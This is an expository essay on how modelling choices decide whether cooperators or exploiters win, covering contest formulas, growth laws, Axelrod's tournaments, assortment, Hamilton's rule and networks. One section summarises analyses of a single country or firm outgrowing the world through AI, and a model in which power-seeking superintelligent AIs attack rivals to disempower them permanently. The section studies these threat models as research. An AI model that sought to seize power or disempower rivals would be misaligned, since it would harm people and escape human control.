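A single contest, however decisive, doesn't make a lead grow; the winnings must add to later efforts. Suppose two sides put in effort in proportion to what they own. In each round, both contribute a tenth of their resources to a prize and divide it according to the formula. At m = 1, a side with 60% of the resources gets back 60% of every prize, so its share stays the same. At m = 2, it gets 69% of the first prize and more of each later one, and after 28 rounds it owns 93%. Below m = 1, its lead shrinks. The growth laws have the same boundary at 1, because when each round's prize is a small part of the total resources,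 a repeated contest with decisiveness m changes the shares along the same path as a fixed-total growth law with p = m and equal k.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asks when rivals can hold one another in check with no authority above them. His examples include gangs in Prohibition Chicago and elephant seals fighting over females. In his model, each contestant divides its resources between production and fighting. He finds that rivals can keep one another in check only if decisiveness is low enough and their incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

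A simple version with two sides shows why. Let them share 100 units of land, and let each spend a fraction f of its land's yield on fighting and live on the rest. Fighting effort is f times land held, and fighting divides the land in the ratio of efforts raised to the power m. Land therefore appears on both sides of the equation, since it is both the prize and the source of effort. Solving for the balance gives

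land₁/land₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m)).

At m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a side that fights 10% harder than its rival holds 10% more land. At m = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the same side holds 2.4 times as much land as its rival. The exponent becomes infinite at m = 1, and no stable balance exists for m ≥ 1.

Incomes can fall below survival level earlier. If each side chooses the f that maximizes its income once the division of land has settled, both choose f = m/(2 − m). At m = 0.5, each side spends a third of its yield on fighting and keeps 33 units, but at m = 0.9, each spends 82% and keeps 9. If a side needs 10 units to survive, the balance collapses at m = 0.89, although neither side has gained any land.

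*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) gets the opposite result by treating each side as a group with a collective action problem, in which members would rather leave the fighting to others. Production and fighting can then stay in balance at a decisiveness above one, though the balance becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. A likely reason is that free-riding makes each group less able to exploit a lead. If so, selfishness within groups helps to prevent any one group from taking everything.

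The other common contest formula depends on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(e₁ − e₂))),

where γ plays the part of decisiveness. This is the curve of the Fermi rule, with effort in place of payoff. Under the ratio formula, 60 against 40 is a much bigger lead than 1,060 against 1,040, while under the difference formula the two are the same. A side that makes no effort still has some chance under the difference formula and none under the ratio formula, provided its rival makes any.

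*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses the difference formula in a model of a whole society. Family lines build up power, which decays without upkeep. Building it faster takes disproportionately more resources. Depending on where it starts, the society settles into equality, dictatorship or oligarchy. Equality is never stable above a certain population size. The formula helps explain why. If a player's chance of winning is P, a little more power raises it in proportion to P(1 − P). With ten equal players, P is 0.1 and this product is 0.09. For a player whose chance has risen to 0.2, it is 0.16, so getting ahead strengthens the incentive to get further ahead. With only two players, P(1 − P) is already at its peak when they are equal, so this effect is absent.

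### Prizes for first place, and wealth that condenses by chance

The most extreme rule gives the whole prize to whoever ranks first, however small the margin. Cooperators do very badly under this rule in the baseline donation game. If 99 cooperators and one defector all play one another, the defector averages 3 per match and the cooperators 1.97, so the defector wins the prize every time. Adding luck to each agent's performance softens the rule. For one standard distribution of luck, the result is exactly the ratio formula, with a higher m when there is less luck.

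Prizes for first place also reward gambling. Suppose five steady agents always score 10, while five gamblers each have a 30% chance of scoring 12 and otherwise score 0. The gamblers average only 3.6, but at least one of them scores 12 and takes the prize in 83% of rounds. A modeller who uses this rule therefore needs each type's full payoff distribution, not just an average like 3x − 1.

One agent can also end up with almost all the wealth when no agent has an advantage. In the yard-sale model, a type of random exchange model, agents meet in pairs and bet a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, say 20%, on a fair coin. Nobody gains or loses on average, but a poorer agent who wins one bet and loses the next has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it started with. Its wealth typically halves about every 34 bets for as long as it remains the poorer one, and eventually a single agent holds almost everything.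 The poorer agent would have to win 55% of its bets to avoid this decline.

Since the bets are fair, an agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share of the wealth. For N agents who start with equal wealth, this chance is 1/N, the same neutral benchmark as for fixation. Simulations are therefore evidence for cooperation only if, over many runs, cooperators end up owning everything more often than their starting share of the wealth predicts. A small levy is enough to stop condensation. If every agent pays 1% of its wealth into a common pot each round and the pot is divided equally, no agent's wealth can fall towards zero.

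### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies a growth law with p above 1 to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth keeps accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. But if it does, a lead measured in years stays the same while the lead in output grows. If the leader starts 50% larger, again a 60/40 split, the laggard is about 14 years behind at today's 3% growth. If both countries later reach the point where their output doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

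One objection Davidson then raises is that countries that trade grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, could not outgrow a bloc of everyone else unless it first reached more than half. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise relative to other countries would take the ratio of United States output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, especially semiconductors. Davidson replies that if cutting off trade reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader would still be ahead, and an economy that doubles within a year or less would soon make up the loss.

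A third objection, which Davidson finds fairly convincing, is that laggards can copy what the leader had to invent. American firms would want to sell their technology abroad, and stopping them would take a large, coordinated government effort. A last objection is that if 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can follow that precedent and outgrow the remaining 25. Parties who foresee this may never begin. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single government could hold the winners together. Representing how coalitions form and split requires a separate model.

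Trade and copying both raise the question Meszéna and Szathmáry asked about molecules, which is whether growth depends on a competitor's own size or on the total. A small extension of the p = 2 law shows how much the answer matters. Let growth per unit of output be k[(1 − d) × own output + d × world output], where d is the degree to which countries share the sources of growth. Two countries start at 60/40 with the same k. If d = 0, world output must grow 16-fold before the leader holds 93% of it. The required growth is about 1,100-fold if d = 0.5, about 370 million-fold if d = 0.8, and 6 × 10¹⁷-fold if d = 0.9. If d = 1, the leader stays at 60% forever. Davidson puts the gain from capturing all the sun's energy at a billionfold, so by that measure, at d = 0.9 growth would run out long before the leader reached 93%. Partial copying does not remove the winner-take-all result, but it can delay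 it indefinitely for practical purposes.

Davidson accepts that technology has limits and that the others would catch up once the leader reached them. A lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to seize lasting resources, chiefly in space. Whether this would also enlarge the lead depends on how decisive the contest is. If a country with 60% of output takes 60% of the solar system, m = 1. For it to take more than 90%, as in Davidson's example of a winner-take-all grab, m would have to be above 5.4. Davidson leaves open whether the contest for space would be that decisive.

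In an appendix, Davidson considers the same question for a single company, with an argument that doesn't require growth to accelerate. The company has a monopoly on advanced AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals catch up. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to exceed the $400 trillion held by everyone else. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI reaches human level, but later came to consider faster doubling, and so this outcome, more plausible.

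### One AI or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, leave growth out of their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether one superintelligent AI will end up in control or several will share it. In their basic model the first power-seeking AI prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defence. The attack takes time A, the defence takes time D, and the second AI starts later by a lag L. The first AI wins if

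A < L + D.

The leader wins whenever either the defence or the lag alone takes longer than the attack. For someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92% under the paper's illustrative probabilities. In another example, where the averages are L = 15, A = 30 and D = 3, with some uncertainty about each, the chance is 0.3%. Raising the average lag to 27 increases it to 50%. The result is very sensitive to quantities that nobody can yet measure.

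Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the AIs choose whether to attack. An AI attacks if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss from failure. With a 92% chance of success, it will attack unless the penalty for failure is at least 11.5 times the gain from victory. They conclude that leaders will nearly always attack unless the penalty is very large. Having more rivals makes attacking less attractive, since a sole winner must defeat all of them. With ten rivals and an independent 92% chance against each, the chance of total victory is 43%, and a penalty of 0.8 times the gain is enough to deter an attack. The chances may not be independent, however, if all ten rivals share the same software flaw. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend, because a rival may strike first.

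Nick Bostrom, whom the paper discusses, had argued that a six-month lead is worth more if progress starts slowly and then accelerates, which is close to Davidson's reasoning. The shape of progress makes no difference in the basic model, because only the order of events counts, not relative strength. The model is in effect a contest with infinite decisiveness. The paper acknowledges that the shape would matter if strength affected the odds.

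Their treatment of bargaining is more relevant to prosocial agents. They assume that the AIs will not settle, since the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. They make an exception for an AI built to tell the truth and keep its bargains, which they say would not maximise expected utility. This seems mistaken, because an agent can place a high value on keeping its word and still maximise expected utility. A modeller could add such agents and see whether they survive.

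### Was the result found or assumed?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers any rival without a defence. They therefore assume that a successful attacker takes everything, and use their model to work out how often an attack succeeds. This is fine as long as nobody cites the model as evidence that conflict between AIs is winner-take-all.

In other models the assumption is harder to see, and can be found by changing a rule and running the model again. Papazyan did this for the prize rule, under which each conflict has a single winner who takes all the resources. Papazyan's *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2024), an earlier version, notes that the results, including the dictatorships, do not depend on this rule, and describes a variant in which players can split the resources peacefully. Power becomes concentrated because of the contest formula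 and the rising cost of building power quickly, so those two assumptions, rather than the prize rule, build the concentration into the model.

Models that use growth laws or repeated contests are best tested by varying the exponent, p, in small steps from below 1 to above it. In the donation game example, cooperators who grow 20% faster and start at 40% win everything at p = 1 and up to p = 1.45, above which the defectors win. If the cooperators start at 10%, the switch comes at p = 1.08. A modeller who set p = 2 because the equation is easy to solve would decide the winner without noticing. It is more honest to report the threshold, with any evidence about which side of it the real case falls on.

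Two further runs are easy to add. In the first, both types are identical except for their labels. If one label still takes over, as in the yard-sale model, the rule produces a winner by itself, so the results count for or against cooperation only if the final shares, averaged over many runs, differ from the starting shares. In the second, the types swap starting positions. If the cooperators win when they start ahead and lose when they start behind, the model shows the value of a head start but very little about cooperation.

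The exponent p has to be estimated from the growth of individual competitors, not from the growth of their total. On a log-log plot of growth per unit against size, the slope is p − 1, so if competitors twice as large grow by twice the percentage, p is 2. Karev and Koonin mention that the growth of the world's population has followed the p = 2 law, but this doesn't mean that populous countries outgrew small ones. The total would follow the same curve if every country's growth rate depended on the world's total population, and then no country would gain on another by being larger.

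## Choosing the types of agent

After defining winning and how agents compete, the modeller has to choose which types of agent to include, and that choice alone can determine which one wins. In the five-round donation game, for example, the modeller could add a type that always cooperates. It earns 10 against itself or tit-for-tat and −5 against a defector, which earns 15. Every entry plays every entry, including a copy of itself, and the one with the highest average score wins.

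| Field | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of each type | 6.33 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| A second always-cooperate entry | 7.25 | 8.25 | 6.25 |

Tit-for-tat wins the first contest, but always-defect wins the second, which differs only in having one more entry of a type that comes last in both.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known contests of this kind and published the results in 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. On each move, both players scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by average score. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 moves, and Anatol Rapoport's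 entry, tit-for-tat, won. Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs. Axelrod kept the lengths of those matches secret so that nobody could plan a defection for the last move.

Axelrod then ran an ecological simulation, in which a program's share of the population in each round depended on its score in the round before. Programs that were never the first to defect came to dominate. Exploiters did well only until the programs they exploited had died out. The small field above behaves similarly. If half the population always cooperates and the rest is divided equally between the other two types, always-defect grows from 25% to about 39% under the replicator equation, then disappears because too few unconditional cooperators remain for it to exploit. About four fifths of the final population plays tit-for-tat. The type that scores highest at the start therefore doesn't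 last. But an ecological simulation only changes the shares of existing entries, so it can't show whether the winner would survive if a new type entered.

### Re-running the second tournament

The code from the first tournament is lost, but the programs entered in the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won about 31%, so with different random numbers Borufsen's program might well have become the famous one. It resembles tit-for-tat but includes a way to break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its partner's play looks random or hostile.

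Knight and colleagues also added newcomers from a modern library of 209 strategies. When they added one at a time, tit-for-tat won 177 of the 209 enlarged tournaments, so 32 newcomers changed the winner, though none won itself. Borufsen's program won 31 of those 32 tournaments and another original entry won the other. Tit-for-tat had originally scored 2.878 and Borufsen's program 2.861, so close that one added opponent could reverse their order by giving Borufsen's program about 1.1 points a move more than it gave tit-for-tat. An opponent that trapped tit-for-tat in mutual defection but let Borufsen's program restore cooperation would do this.

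Knight and colleagues conclude that a single extra entrant helps tit-for-tat, because its share of wins rose from 63% to 85%. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the first counts single tournaments, in which luck plays a large part, while the second comes from matches repeated 250 times, which removes most of the luck. With two, three and four newcomers, tit-for-tat's share of wins was 72%, 61% and 75%.

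The original field suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, many designed programs to cooperate with it, and programs in the field cooperated in 75% of moves. The field was also less varied than one would expect from 63 entries, since a program's scores against just five of them predict nearly all the differences in overall score. In a larger field of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. The best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came 16th.

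Noise also hurts tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat fell below tenth place. Two tit-for-tat players with that error rate cooperate on only about 65% of moves in a 151-move match, because retaliation continues until another error interrupts it. To fix this, *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes that a player who notices its own error temporarily do the opposite of its partner's last move. Axelrod's rules had no errors, so few of his entrants had reason to include such a fix, and Knight and colleagues call the noisy comparison not entirely fair.

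The scoring rule matters even more. Tit-for-tat defects only after its partner has, so it can never outscore its partner in a match. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments because its average score was high, but if he had counted matches won, it would have had none. Winner-take-all competition can resemble counting matches won, because success depends on finishing ahead of a rival.

### Fixed rules, conditional rules, preferences and learning

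The simplest agent follows a fixed rule, such as defecting every time or cooperating 70% of the time. Fixed rules keep the algebra short, but agents that follow them cannot respond to their partners, so they cannot withhold help from defectors.

Conditional rules make an agent's move depend on earlier moves. A rule that remembers one round needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the agent's last move and its partner's. For tit-for-tat, these are 1 after mutual cooperation, 0 after being exploited, 1 after exploiting the partner and 0 after mutual defection. If every probability must be 0 or 1, there are 16 such rules, but with two rounds of memory there are 65,536. Modellers therefore tend to work from a shortlist, which may leave out the strategy that would have won. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013)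 instead includes every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. In its model, players take turns and sometimes make errors. The population settled either on one of two uncooperative strategies or on an alliance led by a strategy called Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then cooperates again.

An agent with preferences assigns values to outcomes and chooses the action it values most. It can play unfamiliar games, including those in which no action is labelled "cooperate". However, the modeller must also specify how far ahead agents look and what they believe about one another. For example, a selfish agent playing against tit-for-tat will defect immediately if it considers only the current round, but will cooperate until the last round if it plans ahead.

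Learning rules let an agent change its behaviour during its lifetime, so it can adapt to partners that the modeller didn't anticipate. They also require more assumptions, such as how fast agents learn, how much they experiment and how they first behave. When partners learn too, each must adapt to behaviour that keeps changing, and a slow learner may lose to an agent with a worse strategy that needs no learning.

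### An agent that infers motives

The Bayesian Reciprocator combines preferences with a form of learning. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, gave it the following utility when it has one partner:

own payoff + (belief that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator) × partner's payoff.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the agent helps if this belief exceeds c/b, or one third. The belief starts at 50%, so the agent helps on its first move. Suppose the alternatives are a selfish type and an altruistic type, at 25% each, and 2.5% of actions are errors. If the partner's first action is a refusal, the belief falls below 5% and the agent stops helping. If the partner has helped once before refusing, the two observations cancel, the belief returns to 50% and the agent keeps helping. The agent doesn't need a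 separate rule for forgiveness, because it treats a refusal as an error whenever the partner's record makes that the more likely explanation.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the cooperative type in populations of ten, in games whose options, costs and benefits changed at every interaction. It became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, it still beat the selfish type at error rates approaching 30%. It also worked without modification when agents never met the same partner twice but could watch one another, though it failed once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions.

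The Bayesian Reciprocator then competed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in a population of 100, against always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and four other standard strategies. It was the most common type in nearly all conditions. The standard cooperative strategies broke down at error rates above 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still came first at two to three times that rate. It also did best among the cooperators when all 16 one-round rules were included.

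These results are impressive, but the choice of competitors favoured the agent in some ways. Its initial beliefs cover exactly the types entered in the tournament, and its calculations use the true error rate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show that changing the initial 50% makes little difference, but they leave for later work the case where agents must discover unknown types. The agent also needs far more computation than tit-for-tat, yet its payoff isn't reduced for this. The first principle in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* is that the strategies in a model should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. A modeller could come closer to that by reducing agents' payoffs for the computation they use, or by giving a selfish rival the same powers of inference.

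The most important omission is a selfish agent that plans ahead. The selfish type in these simulations considers only the present interaction, so it never helps anyone in order to be helped later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake their agent's behaviour without adopting it, but a selfish agent that plans ahead could adopt that behaviour for most of a match and then stop.

### Exploiters that pass for cooperators

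In the five-round game, suppose such an agent plays tit-for-tat for four rounds and defects in the fifth. It earns 11 against tit-for-tat and 8 against its own kind, while tit-for-tat earns 10 and 7 against the same partners. It therefore earns one unit more than tit-for-tat whatever its partner's type, just like a defector in the one-shot game, and it displaces tit-for-tat. An agent that defects in the last two rounds then displaces this one, and the process continues until always-defect takes over.

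With only tit-for-tat and always-defect among 100 agents, rare mutation and β = 0.1, the population consists of tit-for-tat players practically all the time. If the four intermediate types are added and all mutations are equally likely, it consists of tit-for-tat players only about 9% of the time and always-defect players about 31%, and the average payoff per match falls from 10 to 3.9. A modeller who left out the intermediate types would have reported that cooperation was almost certain to win. Concealing the length of the match, as Axelrod did, would remove the intermediate types' advantage, but a modeller making claims about real competitors would have to justify assuming that they don't know the length.

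Impostors also matter when cooperation depends on recognition. *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026) reports that agents who treat different opponents differently can reach high levels of cooperation without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity, as long as they recognise their opponents consistently over several encounters. They don't always do so. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) describes two of the study's simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One switched to near-total cooperation, while the other became selfish.

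The donation game helps to explain why both can happen. While a new type is rare, it earns

3 × (how often residents help it) − (how often it helps residents),

and a resident earns 2 × (how often residents help one another). If residents help one another half the time, they earn 1 each. A newcomer whom they help 80% of the time, and who helps them half the time, earns 1.9 and spreads. How its members treat one another hardly matters until they are common. If they help one another only 10% of the time, the average payoff will drop to 0.2 after they take over. Morozov described the same pattern to Nautilus: a widely liked type spreads very fast, and society eventually collapses if its members dislike one another.

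Under the formula, the outcome also depends on how residents treat strangers. Suppose residents never help one another but treat each new type at random, helping it half the time on average. The average newcomer then earns at least 0.5, even if it always helps the residents, while they earn 0. This assumption about first encounters would make defectors easy to displace. If residents instead refuse to help strangers by default, a newcomer that helps them can only lose.

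A type that helps only its own members can still spread among such residents. Its members lose nothing to defectors and gain 2 whenever they meet one another. This has much the same effect as assortment, though the meetings remain random. But an impostor that looks like a member and never helps gains 3 from each member it fools, so members must detect impostors more than one third of the time to keep them from spreading. Morozov mentioned deception to Nautilus as a subject for future research.

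### Unconditional cooperators and mimics

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) tested whether adding reliable cooperators leads selfish agents to cooperate. In groups of five, each contributor puts 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all five. A contributor gets back r/5 of its own contribution, so it loses by contributing unless r is at least 5, however many of the others contribute. The researchers simulated 1,024 evolving players for 10,000 generations and replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents. Agents that always contributed left the players' threshold for contributing at 5. When players could control the agents, they made the agents contribute but did not become more willing to contribute themselves. Michigan State University's *Study asks*, a summary of the research,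 describes this as making matters worse, but in the paper the players' threshold stayed the same.

Agents that copied the player's own choice did change the incentive. If a share ρ of the four partners are mimics, a player who contributes adds 1 + 4ρ units to the pot on average instead of 1, and the threshold becomes

r = 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls to 2.5 when a quarter of partners are mimics, to 1.67 when half are, and to 1 when all are. Hintze and Adami assume perfect copying. If mimics copy correctly with probability a and otherwise do the opposite, the term 4ρ shrinks to 4ρ(2a − 1). When half the partners are mimics and copy with 90% accuracy, the threshold rises from 1.67 to 1.92.

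Selection never acts on the mimics, so the result does not show that they would outcompete anyone. Contributing lowers a mimic's own payoff, but the model counts only the central player's payoff. If mimics also had to compete for their places, they would be at the usual disadvantage, because a mimic that contributes earns one unit less than a partner that does not. The model suits AI agents that a government or firm maintains regardless of their payoff, but not those that must compete for customers.

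The finding about unconditional cooperators also depends on the game. Dolan (2026), in *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain*, describes a model of tasks that need a minimum number of contributors. In this model, reliable cooperators help group efforts to begin but give others a reason to slack off. In a small example that produces both effects, five agents need at least three contributors to succeed. Everyone gains 3 if the group succeeds, and each contributor loses 1 whether or not it does. An agent's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two others contribute.

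| Unconditional cooperators in each group | Share of other agents who must contribute for contributions to spread | Share of other agents who contribute in the long run | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 62% | 72% |
| 1 | 16% | 55% | 76% |
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 81% |

Adding unconditional cooperators makes the other agents less cooperative, but groups succeed more often. Whether this counts as a gain for cooperation depends on the test the modeller chose beforehand.

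### Testing many fields

Any list of competitors should therefore include unconditional cooperators, since exploiters benefit from them in some games and they change other agents' incentives in some. It should include exploiters that have the same memory and powers of inference as the favoured cooperator and imitate it for as long as they benefit from doing so. It should also include mutants that the modeller did not choose. The least biased way to get them is to admit every strategy up to a given complexity, as Zagorsky and colleagues did. If there are too many to include, the modeller can draw a random sample.

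Results should then cover many fields. Varying the number of entries of each of the three types at the start of this section from one to five gives 125 fields. Tit-for-tat has the highest average score in 71 of them and always-defect in 50, with four ties. Tit-for-tat wins only one of the 25 fields in which it has a single entry, but all 25 in which it has five. These figures are more informative than a victory in any one field because they show that whether tit-for-tat wins depends on how many other entries use it.

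Testing many fields can take little extra computing. Knight and colleagues ran one set of repeated matches for each pair of strategies, then recombined the stored scores into nearly 79 million tournaments. A modeller can also use stored payoffs to calculate fixation probabilities for an evolutionary model, which should test each type both as a newcomer and as a resident. In their earlier study of 164 strategies, Knight and colleagues found that the best invaders were strategies trained to maximise total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise one another.

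## Choosing who meets whom

A handshake helps strategies in the repeated game because copies can use it to recognise one another and cooperate only among themselves. Unconditional cooperators get a similar advantage, without recognising anyone, if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. This is called assortment, and enough of it lets cooperators win even the one-shot donation game.

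### The threshold of one third

Let r be a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. A simple way to produce this gap is to pair each agent with its own type with probability r, and at random otherwise. If cooperators have a share x of the population, a cooperator meets another with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The average payoffs are then

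P_C = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

P_D = b(1 − r)x

P_C − P_D = rb − c

The benefit b no longer cancels, because cooperators receive more help than defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators do better when r is above one third. This condition doesn't depend on their share x, so they can spread even when rare. At r = 0.4, they grow from 1% to 99% in about 46 units of time under the replicator equation.

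The condition rb > c is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, r is genetic relatedness. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) derives an r of one half for siblings who each copy their type from one randomly chosen parent, however common the type is, and one quarter for half-siblings. In the running example, selection therefore favours helping a sibling (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1) but not a half-sibling (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). The rule doesn't require kinship. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that it also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognise and favour one another.

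The rule has this simple form because one agent's help is worth the same whether or not its partner helps too. The five-round game is different. Tit-for-tat loses 1 to a defector and gives it 3, which suggests c = 1 and b = 3, but two tit-for-tat agents earn 10 each rather than 2. The extra 8 arises only when both play tit-for-tat, and its advantage becomes

3r − 1 + 8[r + (1 − r)x].

When tit-for-tat is rare, this is about 11r − 1, so tit-for-tat can invade once r exceeds one eleventh, far below the one third expected from Hamilton's rule. Without assortment, it first had to reach an eighth of the population by chance.

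Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, adds a term of this kind for each way in which the partners' traits interact. Biologists disagree about whether these extra terms are needed. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, holds that the ordinary rule is already general, because b and c can be defined as the slopes of the best-fitting straight lines. Van Veelen agrees that this definition always gives the right direction of selection, but objects that the slopes change with the make-up of the population and no longer measure the effects of the behaviour. This objection is decisive for a modeller who wants to predict what happens when that make-up changes.

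### Selection within and between groups

Assortment often arises because agents interact in groups that differ in their share of cooperators. The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the effects of competition within such groups from competition between them:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is the share of cooperators in a group, and w is the group's average fitness divided by the whole population's. The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster, so it measures selection between groups. The second term averages the change in z inside each group, giving more weight to groups that grow faster.

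Take the two separate populations from the baseline game, with 90% and 10% cooperators, as groups of equal size, and add a background fitness of 10 to every payoff:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 90% | 10% |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Fitness of a defector | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Average fitness | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| Cooperators after one generation | 89.2% | 9.1% |

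The share of cooperators falls within both groups, which lowers their overall share by 0.8 percentage points. But the first group grows faster, which raises the overall share by 2.9 points, so it goes from 50% to 52.1%.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A cooperator meets another cooperator 82% of the time and a defector meets one 18% of the time. The difference is r = 0.64, well above one third. In general, selection between groups contributes in proportion to r(b − c) and selection within groups in proportion to −(1 − r)c, which add up to rb − c. This is why Gardner thinks the decades-long dispute over whether kin selection or group selection explains altruism had little substance.

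However, *Beyond formal equivalence* warns that a positive between-group term doesn't prove that groups compete as units. Suppose a trait gives its owner one extra unit and affects nobody else. With the same two groups, the equation would attribute 64% of the trait's spread to selection between groups, even though the groups play no part in it.

The advantage in the example is also temporary if the groups never mix. If each group grows at a rate equal to its average payoff, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 64% after one unit of time, then falls back to half by time 2.1 and below 6% by time 5, because defectors are taking over the large group too. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps re-creating groups that differ. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports theory and experiments in which self-destructive cooperators persist if the population is repeatedly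 divided into very small groups, most of which contain a single type. The critical average group size was about 1.5.

### Networks and the rule for filling vacancies

On a network, agents play only with their neighbours and spread only to neighbouring positions, so types form clusters without any preference for their own kind. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, find that selection favours cooperators if

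b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours. This holds for weak selection, a network much larger than k, and death-birth updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the vacancy in proportion to their fitness. They compare it to Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in the role of relatedness.

Payoffs on a ring, where k = 2, show why the updating rule matters. Suppose a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors, and everyone plays both neighbours with b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperator at the border earns 1 and the one behind it earns 4. The defector at the border earns 3 and the one behind it earns 0. If the border defector dies, a cooperator with 1 competes against a defector with 0, and if the border cooperator dies, a cooperator with 4 competes against a defector with 3, so the competing cooperator has the higher payoff in both cases.

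Birth-death updating reverses the order. An agent is chosen to reproduce according to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The border now moves when one of the two agents next to it reproduces, where the defector's payoff is 3 and the cooperator's is 1. Under this rule, selection does not favour cooperation at any value of b/c. In a third version, an agent either keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour. Selection then favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds k + 2, a condition the running example does not meet even on a ring.

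*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four updating rules and finds that cooperation can succeed only if fitness matters in the second step, when neighbours compete. If fitness matters in the first step, when the whole population competes, the network does not change the condition for cooperation to succeed. A market where local rivals compete for a failed firm's customers is closer to death-birth updating, while one where the most profitable firm anywhere expands into neighbouring territory is closer to birth-death.

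The number of neighbours is only a rough guide when agents have different numbers of them. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the exact ratio for any network under weak selection and death-birth updating:

critical b/c = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

Here tₙ is the average time that two random walkers take to meet if they start at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps. The longer they take, the less likely agents at those positions are to be of the same type. In a star, where everyone is linked only to a central hub, t₃ equals t₁, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Joining two large stars at their hubs brings the required ratio down to 2.5. Among 1.3 million randomly generated networks, 71% could favour cooperation at some ratio.

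Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each agent in a large network has four ordinary neighbours and one closer partner, with whom it interacts more often and whose strategy it is more likely to adopt. By Allen and colleagues' formula, b/c = 3 is enough if the close tie is at least 4.5 times as strong as each of the others. If all five ties were equally strong, b/c would have to exceed 5.

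These thresholds also assume that an agent's fitness depends only on its own payoff. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets it depend on neighbours' payoffs too. When a neighbour's success slightly reduces an agent's fitness, as it would in a contest for rank, cooperation needs a higher b/c. Stronger comparison can reverse the condition, so that b/c must be *below* the threshold. Scale-free networks, which also appear in models of AI races, have a few highly connected hubs. In these networks, a single agent whose fitness depends on its neighbours' payoffs shifts the threshold roughly in proportion to its number of links.

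### Which preferences survive

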